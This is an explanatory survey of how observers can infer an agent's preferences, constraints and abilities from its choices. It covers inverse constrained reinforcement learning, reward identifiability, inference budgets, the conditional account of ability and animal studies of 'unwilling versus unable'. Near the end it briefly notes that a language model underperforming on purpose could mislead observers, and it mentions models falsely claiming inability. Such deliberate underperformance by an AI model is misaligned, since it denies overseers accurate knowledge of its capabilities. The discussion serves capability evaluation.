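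Scobee and Sastry take the reward as known and infer *constraints*, meaning states, actions or features of the environment that the agent must avoid. Researchers call this field *inverse constrained reinforcement learning*. Li and colleagues' method instead infers what the person likes, and requires knowing which options are possible.

The method assumes that an agent is more likely to take a route with a higher reward, but does not always take the best one. Let R(ξ) be the total reward of a route ξ, let C be a set of constraints, and let D be the routes that the observer has seen. If none of these routes breaks C, their likelihood is

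P(D | C) = Π e^R(ξ) / Z(C), multiplying over every route ξ in D.

If any observed route breaks C, the likelihood is 0. Z(C) is the sum of e^R(ξ) over all the routes that C allows. The observed routes and their rewards are fixed, so C otherwise affects the likelihood only through Z(C). The best constraints therefore remove the most attractive unused routes without removing any that the agent took.

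In an invented example, a robot crosses a three-by-three grid from the middle cell on the left to the middle cell on the right. It moves one cell at a time, never enters a cell twice, and gets a reward of −1 per move. Walls separate the centre cell from the cells above and below it, which leaves three routes. The straight route takes two moves, and the routes round the north and the south take four each. Without any constraints, Z is e⁻² + 2e⁻⁴, or about 0.172, so the robot should take the straight route in 79% of runs and each of the others in 11%.

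Suppose an observer watches ten runs and the robot never goes through the centre. The table gives the likelihood of the runs in two cases.

| Forbidden cells | Five runs north, five south | All ten runs north |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 2 in 10 billion | about 2 in 10 billion |
| The centre | 1 in 1,024 | 1 in 1,024 |
| The centre and a cell on the southern route | 0 | 1 |

In both cases, forbidding the centre makes the runs about five million times as likely. If the robot used both detours, the method adds no further constraints. If it always went north, forbidding the south as well makes the runs another 1,024 times as likely.

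A locked door in the south could explain why the robot went north every time, but so could a fixed tie-breaking rule, since the two routes earn the same reward. The formula assumes that an agent takes equally good routes equally often, so the method infers a constraint in the south even when the robot is only following a tie-breaking rule. It would make the same error if the robot preferred the north, for example because the floor there was smoother, and the given reward left that preference out.

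### What the method calls a constraint

Even when the method correctly finds that something is off limits, it does not give the reason. Scobee and Sastry give the example of a car whose general model allows speeds up to 500 km/h and accelerations up to 12 m/s². On a particular road, a speed limit may prohibit more than 100 km/h, and the engine may be too weak for more than 4 m/s². The method represents both constraints in the same way, by removing actions from the model. But the engine's weakness is an environment limit, because no offer or instruction could make the car accelerate faster. If the car can exceed 100 km/h, a driver who obeys the speed limit could break it but prefers the slower plans.

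The method also needs a safeguard against forbidding too much. If it can forbid any combination of states and actions, it fits the data best by forbidding everything the agent has not been seen doing. Scobee and Sastry add one simple constraint at a time, starting with the one that removes the most probability, and stop when the next would barely improve the fit. They measure fit by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when the predicted and observed frequencies match, and generally require an improvement of more than 0.1. Forbidding the southern route in the small grid improves the fit by about 0.69, so this safeguard would not prevent the mistake.

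They tested the method on a 9×9 grid with 100 simulated runs from the bottom-left corner to the bottom-right. The constraints it inferred on features, actions and states were all correct, but it missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. A robot heading right almost never needs that move, so the ban hardly affected its behaviour. With fewer than ten runs and a very low stopping threshold, the predictions could fit the data closely even though a large share of the inferred constraints were false.

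In another test, Scobee and Sastry used other researchers' data on 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on the floor. They first learned the reward from walks through the same space without the obstacle. The method correctly inferred that something was blocking the centre, but it also marked three empty squares as blocked. This is better evidence about why people took their routes than the routes around the obstacle would be alone, because the data also show how people moved when nothing was in the way.

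*Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) builds on this formulation and adopts Scobee and Sastry's likelihood. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, list it among the methods that handle continuous states and actions. According to Liu and colleagues, inverse constrained reinforcement learning methods usually train an imitator to earn as much reward as possible under the current constraints, then compare it with the expert. If the imitator goes somewhere the expert avoids, the method adds a constraint there and retrains the imitator, repeating this until the two behave alike.

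Methods for inferring constraints generally treat the reward as observable and look for the smallest set of constraints that explains the behaviour the reward does not. *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (2022) learns only the constraint because it is difficult to tell whether an expert is obeying a constraint, maximising a reward or doing both. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a similar reason, noting that different combinations of rewards and constraints can explain the same demonstrations. For a black-box agent, someone would have to supply the reward, and any mistake in it could show up as a constraint.

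### Whether a large penalty can be told from a prohibition

Suppose the centre cell of the small grid is open, but entering it adds a penalty. The straight route then has a cost of 2 plus the penalty, and each detour has a cost of 4. A robot that always takes a lowest-cost route will avoid the centre whenever the penalty is more than 2, just as it would if the cell were banned.

If a robot sometimes takes a worse route, its choices can show whether crossing the centre is banned or only penalised. With a penalty of 3, it should cross the centre in about 16% of runs, and a single crossing is enough to rule out a ban. With a penalty of 10, it should cross in about 1 run in 6,000, so an observer who watched 1,000 runs would have an 85% chance of seeing no crossing. Small penalties are fairly easy to distinguish from a ban if the noise in the agent's choices fits the model, but large ones may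 require more data than is available.

Liu and colleagues also define constraints that lie between the two. Each action has a cost, and the agent must keep its expected total cost below a threshold. If the threshold is the lowest possible cost, the constraint is *hard* and the agent may never exceed the threshold. If the threshold is higher, the constraint is *soft* and the agent may exceed the threshold in some runs as long as its average cost stays below it. *Learning Behavioral Soft Constraints from Demonstrations* (2022) also uses "soft" for constraints that each carry a numerical penalty, and the agent tries to keep the total penalty small.

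Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth (2024), in *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that under certain conditions inferring a constraint is the same problem as inferring a penalty. A standard way to train an agent with a reward *r* and a constraint on a cost *c* is to have it maximise *r* − λ*c*, adjusting the weight λ until the agent satisfies the constraint. If the cost is also unknown, a method that learns it can include the weight in the cost, since a cost of 5 with a weight of 2 has the same effect as a cost of 10 with a weight of 1. Hugessen and colleagues prove that the separate weight is unnecessary if the set of possible cost functions is a convex cone, which they define as a set that contains every non-negative multiple of each cost function in it. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning can then infer the constraint. They report that their simpler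 method performs as well as or better than earlier ones on a set of simulated control tasks.

This helps someone who wants to train a safe imitator, but it makes the learned function harder to interpret. A high penalty at the centre of the grid may stand for a wall, a rule or a strong dislike. The difference can matter on a new task. If a robot minimises the sum of its moves and penalties, a penalty of 3 keeps it out of the centre when the detours take two extra moves but not when they take four, whereas a ban would keep it out in both cases.

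More recent methods use several tasks to get some of this information. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) describes a procedure that looks for one constraint to explain an expert's behaviour on several tasks, each with its own known reward. If going through the centre would save two moves on one task and ten on another, and the expert avoids it on both, a small penalty for entering the centre no longer explains the expert's choices. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) describes a method that also chooses the start and goal of the next demonstration to reduce uncertainty about the constraint, which amounts to an experiment on the task.

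*Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) tries to infer the constraints shared by experts with different objectives, along with each expert's preferences. Having different objectives helps because a constraint should affect all the experts, while a preference may affect only one. But a preference that every expert has, or a tie-breaking rule in code that they all run, will still look like a shared constraint. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (2026) also addresses the problem, with a method that learns to avoid collisions in tasks with a quadcopter and a swimmer.

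### Inferring how far an agent searches

None of these methods models an agent that fails to find a valid plan because it stops searching too soon. Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, try to infer the limit on an agent's search along with its goals. In their example, an agent in a maze goes to a blue star when that is the only star, and to an orange star when it can easily find both. When the orange star is harder to find, though no farther away, the agent goes to the blue one. Its ranking of the stars has not changed, so its search probably ended before it found the way to the orange star.

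The usual model of imperfect choice, the *Boltzmann* model, cannot explain this. It makes the probability of an action proportional to e^βR, where R is the action's value and β controls how reliably the agent picks good actions. Both mazes offer the same values, so the model predicts the same choice in each. Jacob and colleagues instead use an unknown *inference budget*, the number of steps for which the agent runs its planning algorithm. The probability of action *a* in state *s* is

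P(*a* | *s*) = Σ P(*b*) · P(*a* | *s*, R, *b*), summing over every budget *b*.

P(*b*) is the probability that the agent plans for *b* steps, and the other term is the probability that it would then choose *a*. Fitting the model means finding the rewards and budget probabilities that make the observed actions most likely. This is practical for *anytime* algorithms, which can stop after any number of steps and still give an answer. A 20-step search also produces the results for 1 to 19 steps, so testing all the budgets takes no longer than testing the largest.

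In their first experiment, simulated agents walked through mazes with five exits, each with its own reward. The agents looked 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 moves ahead and used a rule of thumb to estimate the value of positions at that depth. The researchers fitted several models to the agents' moves and tested them on new positions.

| Model | Next moves predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Every agent looks 0 moves ahead | 5% |
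| Every agent looks 20 moves ahead | 16% |
| Boltzmann model | 20% |
| Inferred budgets | 44% |

The budget model recovered the agents' true search depths almost perfectly, while the Boltzmann model found no significant difference between the agents. Jacob and colleagues suggest that the remaining errors came from wrong estimates of the exits' rewards, so the method may have inferred the agents' limits more accurately than their preferences. It also had a large advantage, because the researchers generated the moves with the same search procedure and rule of thumb that the model assumes. A real black-box agent might search differently.

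Jacob and colleagues also tested the model on data from 948 games, with 46,994 rounds, in which a human speaker sees three colours and describes one so that a listener can pick it out. The budget is the number of times that a player reasons about how the other will interpret or choose the words. The model inferred that the weakest players spoke literally, while stronger players sometimes took the listener's reasoning into account. These inferred budgets seem reasonable, but they hardly helped the model identify the speaker's colour. When the games were grouped by skill, it was right 84.0% of the time, against 83.9% for the Boltzmann version. When they were grouped by difficulty, it scored 82.7%, below both the Boltzmann version (83.5%) and the literal model (83.3%).

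In chess, the budget is the number of positions a player examines. The inferred budget was larger for stronger players, for players who faced stronger opponents, and in games with more time per move. The model inferred the budgets from the moves, and time limits should affect how long people think, so this pattern supports the interpretation that the budget measures effort. With players grouped by strength, the model predicted 44.17% of moves, compared with 43.77% for a rival that varied a different search setting and 42.06% for a model that only imitated human moves. But the researchers assumed that everybody wanted to win, and learned one estimate of how good positions are before fitting the budgets. The experiment therefore did not test whether the method can separate a player's goals from their limits.

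For the robot arm, a budget model could help if the arm chooses C because its search stops before it finds the plan onto B. An observer would need runs that vary how hard that plan is to find but not how good it is to carry out. The model would not cover a slipping gripper or a camera affected by glare, since more planning would not fix either. The model also assumes that an agent chooses equally valued actions equally often, so a fixed tie-breaking rule would tend to raise the estimated reward of whatever the arm picks.

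### What each method has to assume

Each method assumes part of the explanation so that it can infer the rest. Researchers have proved that inference from choices can fail without such assumptions. The last column shows the likely result when an agent ranks two plans equally but always picks the same one.

| Method | What it holds fixed | What it infers | How a fixed tie-breaking rule would appear |
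|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | The feasible plans in each situation, and preferences that do not depend on them | How strongly a person prefers each plan | As a strong preference |
| Narcomey and colleagues | The goal and the robot's actions | Which extra conditions a user would like plans to meet | It would not arise if the user answers "no preference" |
| Scobee and Sastry | The reward, and the absence of violations in the data | Which states, actions and features are off limits | As a prohibition |
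| Hugessen and colleagues | The reward, and the safety of the expert's behaviour | A cost for each state and action | As a cost on the unused plan |
| Jacob and colleagues, in the maze | The search procedure and the form of the rule of thumb | The reward of each exit and the depth of search | As a higher reward for the chosen exit |

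## The view that choices alone cannot identify the cause

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that every possible reward fits an agent's policy if the observer assumes nothing about how the agent turns a reward into actions. They give the observer the complete policy and full knowledge of the environment, which is more than any real observer has. The observer can therefore predict every action but still cannot tell which reward explains it.

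Armstrong and Mindermann divide an agent into a *reward* and a *planner*. The reward R gives each action in each state a number between −1 and 1. The planner p takes a reward and returns a policy, so it contains all the agent's skill, bias and error. A pair (p, R) is compatible with a policy π if p(R) = π. Every reward belongs to a compatible pair, because there is always a planner that returns π whatever reward it receives.

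### Three accounts of the robot arm

The arm in the blocks example puts A on C when C is clear and on B when a lid covers C. Armstrong and Mindermann describe three "degenerate" pairs that can produce any policy, including this one:

| Account | Reward | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| A fully rational arm | 1 for whatever the arm does, 0 for anything else | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward |
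| An arm that minimises the opposite reward | −1 for whatever the arm does, 0 for anything else | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward |
| An arm with no reward at all | 0 for everything | Returns the observed policy regardless of the reward |

The fully rational arm prefers C when C is clear. The arm with no reward ranks everything equally and follows a fixed rule, so it resembles an arm with a tie-breaking rule. It is just as easy to write a pair for an agent limit, in which the reward is higher for B but the planner cannot find a plan onto B while C is clear. Only an environment limit is easy to recognise, because the observer already knows which actions are possible.

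These ambiguities matter most to someone who wants to act on the agent's reward, such as a helper trying to give a person what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show that, whatever the helper does, some reward that fits the agent's choices would make the helper's loss at least half the worst possible.

### Why the simplest account may be the wrong one

When several theories fit the same data, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by its *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that produces it. A program for any compatible pair needs only one short extra instruction, to apply the planner to the reward, to produce the policy, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy. A program for the policy also needs only a few extra instructions to produce any of the three degenerate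 pairs, so these are all close to the minimum length.

Simplicity also fails to distinguish a reward from its opposite. A planner that minimises the negative of a reward can choose exactly the same actions as one that maximises the reward, and reversing both signs adds very little to the program.

Armstrong and Mindermann go further and conjecture that the correct account of a human is more complex than the degenerate ones, so a preference for simplicity would favour the wrong answer. A good account of a person would have to specify the size of each bias, such as how much an irrelevant number changes what the person will pay for chocolate. People also disagree about which choices are irrational, and may judge differently when the questions come in a different order. The account would therefore need information that is not in the person's behaviour.

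This conjecture is less convincing for an engineered planner. The true account of the arm might be a short search program, a table of costs and an input file. But the planner with no reward can contain the same program and table in its fixed rule, so it need not be much longer than the true account. A preference and a tie also differ very little in program length, because the only difference may be whether one cost is 3 or 2.

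The result depends on the programming language, since someone could design one in which the correct pair takes a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore consider only languages that can express basic operations, such as reversing a sign, in a few instructions. They also show that counting the program's running time does not solve the problem, although for two of the three pairs this result requires a planner that can read the reward's code. Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward also fails, because each degenerate pair has at least one very simple part.

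### What remains unknown when the planner is known

Suppose the observer knows that the agent always chooses an optimal action. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) work out which rewards the observer still could not tell apart with unlimited data. The answer depends on how the agent chooses when several actions are optimal.

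They call an optimal policy *maximally supportive* if it takes every optimal action with positive probability. They prove that an observer can tell from such a policy which actions are optimal in each state, and that two rewards are indistinguishable exactly when they make the same actions optimal. If the arm followed such a policy and sometimes chose B and sometimes C, the observer would know that the two were tied. If it always chose C, the observer would know that C was better, but not by how much.

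A fixed tie-breaking rule hides this information. If an agent may leave out some of its optimal actions, an unused action may be just as good as the one it takes. Skalse and colleagues consider it a mild error to assume a maximally supportive policy when the aim is to compute a good policy, because the learned reward won't make a bad action look optimal. But the error is serious for someone diagnosing the arm, who would mistake every fixed tie-breaking rule for a preference.

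An agent with Boltzmann noise reveals more, because it gives every action some chance. With β again standing for its reliability, its choices between B and C satisfy

value of C − value of B = (1/β) · ln(P(C) / P(B)).

Here an action's value includes the rewards that follow it. The agent chooses actions of equal value equally often, but if C's value is higher by 1 and β = 1, it chooses C about 73% of the time. With enough data, an observer can distinguish a tie from a preference.

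Even so, the observer cannot recover the exact reward for each step. One reason is *potential shaping*, which replaces a reward R with

R′(*s*, *a*, *s*′) = R(*s*, *a*, *s*′) + γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*).

The function Φ gives each state a number, and γ is the discount applied to rewards one step later. Suppose γ is 0.9, and Φ is 10 when A is over C and 0 otherwise. Moving A over C now earns an extra 9, and the next move loses 10, which is discounted to 9 when valued at the earlier step. The two changes cancel, so the arm behaves as before, even though the new reward makes holding A over C look valuable. Skalse and colleagues prove that the only other change allowed is to alter the rewards for an action's possible outcomes while keeping their average the same.

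Papers from 2025 and 2026 find much the same limit. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) explains that a noisy policy of this kind depends only on differences between actions, and adds a convention for choosing one of the rewards that match the policy. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), more data cannot remove the ambiguity that shaping leaves. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to more general state and action spaces, and also allows arbitrary rewards for anything the agent has zero probability of doing. For games, *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) finds that one fixed pair of policies may not identify the exact reward, and instead looks for a reward that leads to roughly the same best responses.

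*Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a formula describing every reward that fits a noisy policy. The formula uses the logarithm of each action's probability, which is undefined when the probability is zero, so it does not apply to an arm that never chooses B when C is clear.

### One choice with four explanations

Suppose the arm is holding A, C is clear, and putting A on C has a reward of 1. The arm always chooses C. The last column shows what it would do if it chose at random among the best options it could find and carry out.

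| Explanation | Reward for B | Observed choice | Choice if it randomised ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rewards are equal and C is first in the file | 1 | Always C | C or B |
| C has a higher reward | 0 | Always C | Always C |
| A lid covers B | Any number, even 100 | Always C | Always C |
| B is available, but the search cannot find the plan | Any number, even 100 | Always C | Always C |

An observer who knew that the arm broke ties at random could rule out equal rewards, and one who could see the table would know whether a lid was on B. But the observer would also have to know how well the arm searches in order to tell whether C had a higher reward or the search had failed.

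If B is covered, the arm's behaviour gives no information about the reward for B, because no available action can earn it. Once someone removes the lid, an arm with a reward of 100 for B should switch to B, while an arm with a reward of 0 should keep choosing C.

### Learning how the agent plans

A student starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and finishes late. The student may have underestimated the work, as most people would conclude, or may have wanted to finish even later and overestimated it. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, use this example to explain why an observer needs a model of how people plan. They tested whether a program could learn both that model and the reward from behaviour.

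They first assumed that an agent plans the same way in similar environments. This prevents the observer from inventing a new planner for every task, but an optimal agent still looks the same as one that consistently minimises the opposite reward. They therefore tried two further assumptions. In one version, the program was given the rewards for some tasks and used them to learn the planner. In the other, they assumed the agent was close to optimal, so the program started with a planner trained on optimal behaviour and then adjusted the planner and rewards together.

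The tests used simulated agents on 14×14 grids. Some were optimal, while others had biases such as looking only a few steps ahead or underestimating risk, and each type also had a noisy version. The researchers measured the true reward an optimal planner would earn by following the inferred reward, as a percentage of the maximum. All the versions in the table used a neural network as the planner.

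| Assumption | Average percentage of maximum reward |
|---|---|
| The agent is optimal | 67.0% |
| The agent has Boltzmann noise | 79.7% |
| The rewards are known for 7,000 of 8,000 tasks | 89.5% |
| The agent is close to optimal | 86.4% |
| Neither known rewards nor near-optimality | 2.6% |

The version in the last row best predicted an optimal agent's actions. On new grids with the same rewards but different walls, it predicted 72.4% of them correctly, compared with 63.6% for the version that assumed near-optimality. Yet its inferred rewards were almost useless. They scored 2.6% for all twelve types of agent, which suggests that they had little to do with the agent being observed. Good predictions are therefore weak evidence that the inferred reward is right.

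Results are mixed on separating an agent's preferences from its limits. The closest case to a limit is the short-sighted agent, which may take a small nearby reward because it does not plan far enough ahead to find a larger one. Without noise, learning this agent's planner from known rewards scored 81.0%, slightly below the 82.8% from assuming the agent was optimal. With noise, the learned planner scored 95.6%, compared with 90.8% for the better fixed assumption.

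Shah and colleagues also replaced the neural network with a more exact planner. This raised the score for an optimal agent to 98.1%, but the same planner scored only 8.7% when the agent had Boltzmann noise. An accurate model of planning can therefore work very well, but it is risky if the observer assumes the wrong kind of agent. A known bias can also reveal a preference. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational agent avoids a hole whichever of two rewards is larger, while an optimistic agent risks the hole to go towards the larger one.

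Assuming that the arm is near-optimal rules out the account in which it minimises the opposite reward. The assumption does not distinguish a tie from a preference, because choosing C is optimal in both cases. Tasks with known rewards could show that the arm always picks the first of two equal options. But if C comes first in a task with unknown rewards, the arm would choose it whether the rewards were equal or C's was higher.

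### Watching the agent in many environments

The other main reply is to change the environment and watch the agent again. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) distinguishes two kinds of ambiguity. *Experimental* ambiguity arises when two rewards both fit the agent's behaviour in the environments seen so far but would lead to different behaviour in others. *Representational* ambiguity remains after every possible experiment, because some changes, such as doubling every reward or adding the same number to all of them, never affect which actions are optimal.

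Amin and Singh prove that a small number of well-chosen environments can remove the experimental ambiguity for an optimal agent, with one exception. An agent with the same reward everywhere can behave in any way, including exactly like an agent with preferences, so complete indifference remains a possible explanation after any number of these experiments.

Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also let the observer add a known reward to each task, and the agent maximises the sum of that reward and its own. If an engineer could do this with the arm, she could vary a bonus for putting A on B and see when the arm switched from C to B. Suppose the arm's own reward for C is 0.3 higher than for B, and the engineer knows only that the gap is between 0 and 1. With a bonus of 0.5 the arm chooses B, so the gap is at most 0.5. With 0.25 it chooses C, so the gap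 is at least 0.25. If she tests the midpoint each time, each trial halves the range, and after ten trials she knows the gap to within about 0.001.

If the rewards are equal, every bonus makes the arm choose B. Ten trials would show that any preference for C is smaller than about 0.001, but not that there is none. The engineer can also use the bonuses as a unit for measuring rewards, and can rule out complete indifference if the arm ever turns one down. The only remaining ambiguity is a constant added to every reward, which does not affect behaviour.

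These guarantees require the observer to choose the tasks. When someone else chooses them, Amin and colleagues can guarantee a limit on the number of significant mistakes a learner makes, but not that it identifies the reward. In the simplest case, the same task comes up every time, and the learner can copy the agent perfectly without finding out why it acts as it does.

Skalse and colleagues also warn about learning a reward in one environment and using it in another. Suppose the gripper never slips during training. Any reward for dropping A on the table would fit the data, because A is never dropped there. If the gripper then becomes unreliable, the learned reward could lead to almost any prediction. Their general theorem applies when the reward depends on both an action and its outcome. More varied training can help. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites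 a 2022 proof that training in sufficiently different environments, with linearly independent transition matrices, guarantees that the learned reward transfers even if it is not fully identified.

The ambiguity about an unknown planner remains, because Amin and colleagues assume that the agent is optimal and counts the added reward. An arm that treated every bonus as a penalty and chose the lowest total would always act the same way as an optimal arm, so confusing the two would not affect predictions. But a limit on the arm's planning could matter in a new task.

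A large bonus may expose such a limit without identifying it. If the arm's own rewards for B and C differ by at most 1, a bonus of 2 for B should make it choose B. If it still chooses C, at least one of the engineer's assumptions is wrong. B may be unavailable, the arm may be unable to find or carry out the plan, or the bonus may have no effect on its ranking.

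## The view that an ability is what the agent achieves when it tries

On the *conditional account* of ability, an agent can do something if it would reliably succeed were it to try. An engineer could therefore settle whether the robot arm can put A on B by telling it to do so and observing the result. The arm's long record of choosing C is not evidence either way, because it was not trying to reach B on those occasions.

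### From golfers to language models

Philosophers developed the account to explain what it means to say that someone could have acted differently. G. E. Moore suggested in 1912 that it may mean that the person would have acted differently if they had chosen to. J. L. Austin objected in *Ifs and Cans* (1956) with the case of a golfer who misses a short putt and is angry because he could have holed it. He may be right about his ability even though he tried and missed. The account avoids this problem if it requires only reliable success, because a golfer who holes nine such putts in ten then counts as able to hole them, despite missing this one.

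Luck causes the opposite problem. In *Will, Freedom and Power* (1975), Anthony Kenny argued that a poor darts player who hits the bull once by chance does not have the ability to hit it. He also pointed out that someone can draw a card from a face-down pack, and it will be red or black, but they can't draw a red one at will, or a black one.

In *What Is It for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin (2024) apply the conditional account to machine learning. Roughly, they hold that a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". They put "tried" in quotation marks because a model need not want anything, so somebody has to specify what counts as trying.

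Defining ability this way also requires a standard for reliability. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) uses two thresholds for the probability that a model solves a task. Success counts as effectively impossible below the lower threshold, which is close to zero, and as reliable above the higher one. A model that solves a problem once in 50 attempts might fall between the two.

### What counts as a try

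For a search planner, trying to do something means running with that outcome as the goal. The A* planner described earlier had the goal "A on B or C", so it was not trying for B in particular. If an engineer changes the goal to "A on B", the arm succeeds when the search returns a plan before running out of resources and the gripper then carries out that plan. Glare might prevent the gripper from carrying out the plan even when the search returns one.

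A trained policy may have no input for a goal. When Verma and colleagues' program asked policy-following agents to reach particular states, it recorded "false" whenever the policy led elsewhere. On the conditional account, this doesn't show that the agent was unable to reach the requested state, because it wasn't trying to. To make a policy-following arm try for B, an engineer would have to change its reward and retrain it, unless its makers had trained it to accept different goals.

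It is hard to tell whether a language model is trying to do what it was asked. When Bramblett and colleagues' grid agent failed to get a nearby key, for example, it may not have been trying to reach it. A clearer prompt, a worked example, a tool or further training might change the result. Researchers call such attempts to bring out an agent's best performance *elicitation*. Models also sometimes refuse a request or claim that they cannot fulfil it, and neither response counts as trying.

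### When an agent cannot try

The standard objection to the conditional account is that an agent may be unable to try. In an example from Keith Lehrer (1968), a person has a pathological aversion to red sweets. He would succeed in taking one if he chose to, because his hand works. But he can't bring himself to choose to, so it seems wrong to say he is able to take one.

Similarly, no request or offer will get a policy-following arm with fixed weights to put A on B while C is clear, so the arm has a hard capability limit. On the conditional account, the arm still seems able to do this, because the same motors would carry A to B if the weights were different.

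One repair is to require that the agent can try and that it would succeed if it did. Philosophers object that this is circular, because it explains one "can" with another. An engineer can avoid the circle more easily with a machine by listing the changes to it that she allows. For example, the arm may be unable to reach B with its present weights but able to after an hour of retraining. If only the present weights count, the arm has an agent limit, but if retraining counts too, it may have a preference that its training reward produced. The two descriptions are compatible as long as each states which changes are permitted.

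### What follows from an inability

*A Logic of Inability* (Wang 2026) studies inability with Coalition Logic, a formal language for describing what groups of agents can guarantee. A group is unable to ensure an outcome if, whatever its members do together, the other agents have a response that prevents it. Inability in this sense is the negation of ability, and Wang proves that adding it does not let the logic express anything new. The paper's contribution is to work out which conclusions follow from an inability and which do not.

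An agent that cannot ensure a goal cannot ensure a stronger version of it. If the arm cannot put A on any block, it cannot put A on B. But an arm that cannot build a tower of all three blocks may still be able to put A on B. A test for inability is therefore most informative when it uses the least demanding version of the task.

An agent can be able to ensure that one of two outcomes happens without being able to ensure either one in particular. Wang proves this with a small model in which one agent has a single action and another agent's choice determines the result. The arm with only one lid on its table fits this model. When told to stack A, it always puts A on a block, but which block depends on the technician's lid. The arm can therefore guarantee "B or C" but not B specifically or C specifically, just as Kenny's card player can guarantee a card but not its colour.

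Cooperation can also remove an inability. The arm cannot put A on B while the lid is there, but the arm and the technician can do it together. If the two of them could not do it together, the arm could not do it alone. One agent's inability to guarantee an outcome does not mean that another agent can prevent it. Suppose the arm commits to a block at the same moment as the technician drops the lid on one of the blocks. The arm cannot guarantee that A ends up on a block, and the technician cannot guarantee that it doesn't.

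Wang distinguishes what an agent is unable to do from what it doesn't do, since an agent may be able to ensure an outcome and never choose the action that would ensure it. But the logic covers only a single step, and it does not distinguish a lack of options from limited resources, computations that would take too long, or actions the agent is unaware of. If a suitable action exists, Wang's definition counts an arm as able even if its search never finds that action. The conditional account would call that arm unable, because it would fail if it tried. Wang's definition therefore suits limits set by the environment, while limits in the agent itself need something like the conditional account.

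### Telling an unwilling person from an unable one

An observer who cannot set an agent's goal may still be able to see whether it is trying. Experiments suggest that animals and infants respond to signs of effort even when the outcome is the same. Researchers use failed actions to study this. *Unwilling or unable?*, a study of dogs, explains that when a person's action succeeds, the goal and the result match, so researchers cannot tell which one the observer is responding to.

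In *'Unwilling' versus 'unable'*, Call, Hare and colleagues (2004) had a person repeatedly pass food to chimpanzees through a glass panel and then, on some trials, stop. Tomasello (2022), who helped to run the experiment, describes its design in *Social cognition and metacognition in great apes*. In three versions the person was unwilling to hand over the food, and stared at it, ate it, or teased the chimpanzee with it. The researchers matched each of these with two versions in which the person was unable to hand over the food, but the food and the person's gaze moved in much the same way. They matched teasing with dropping the food so that it rolled back, and with trying and failing to force it through a small hole.

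The chimpanzees got no food in any of these trials, but they produced more behaviours and left the testing station earlier when the person was unwilling rather than unable. Tomasello describes them as frustrated or impatient with the unwilling person and patient with the unable one.

Behne, Carpenter, Call and Tomasello (2005) ran a similar experiment in which a woman handed toys to infants. Infants aged 9, 12 and 18 months showed more impatience, such as by reaching for the toy or looking away, when she was unwilling to give it to them than when she was unable to. Six-month-olds did not react differently in the two cases.

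Schünemann, Keller and colleagues (2021), in *Dogs distinguish human intentional and unintentional action*, tested 51 dogs. An experimenter passed each dog treats through a gap in a transparent partition, then either pulled a treat back, dropped it, or found the gap blocked. In every case the treat ended up on the floor on the experimenter's side, and the dog could walk round to it. The researchers calculated what share of its total waiting time each dog spent in each of the three conditions.

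| What the experimenter did | Average share of the dog's waiting time |
|---|---|
| Pulled the treat back | 43% |
| Dropped it | 32% |
| Could not get it through the blocked gap | 25% |

The dogs hesitated longest when the experimenter had withheld the treat on purpose. They may have understood her intention, but Schünemann and colleagues note that dogs could instead have learned that they won't get food when a person makes a certain movement. According to *‘Unwilling’ versus ‘unable’*, a study of Tonkean macaques, chimpanzees in one related experiment preferred a box that a person had marked deliberately to one marked by accident, but a similar experiment did not show this preference.

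An observer of the arm could use the same kind of information. Suppose someone asks for A on B and the block ends up on the table. A model that records only the starting state, the request and the final state would not show whether the arm reached towards B and misjudged the distance or never moved towards B at all. A near miss suggests an agent limit. An arm that goes straight to C is harder to interpret, because it may prefer C or have learned from many near misses to give up on B.

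Apparent effort can also mislead. The experimenter who dropped the treat was only pretending to be clumsy. The dogs' reactions show that they distinguished her apparent accident from a refusal, but she could have handed over the treat in both cases. A language model that underperformed on purpose could mislead an observer in the same way.

### Measuring tendencies separately from abilities

A *propensity* is how strongly an agent tends towards one kind of behaviour when it could do otherwise. In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) measure propensities in language models with a formula adapted from the theory of educational testing. A standard formula in that theory gives the probability that someone answers a question correctly as σ(*a*(θ − *b*)), where θ is the person's ability, *b* is the difficulty of the question, and σ(*x*) = 1/(1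 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability. The probability of a correct answer always rises with ability, and *a* sets how sharply it rises.

More of a propensity may help or harm. One of their questions offers $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30, or a 1% chance of $500. The best choice on average is the 50% chance of $30, which a very cautious model would avoid, as would a reckless one. The researchers therefore give each question a lower limit *l* and an upper limit *u*, and let θ stand for the model's propensity:

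P(success) = A · σ(*a*′(θ − *l*)) · σ(*a*′(*u* − θ)).

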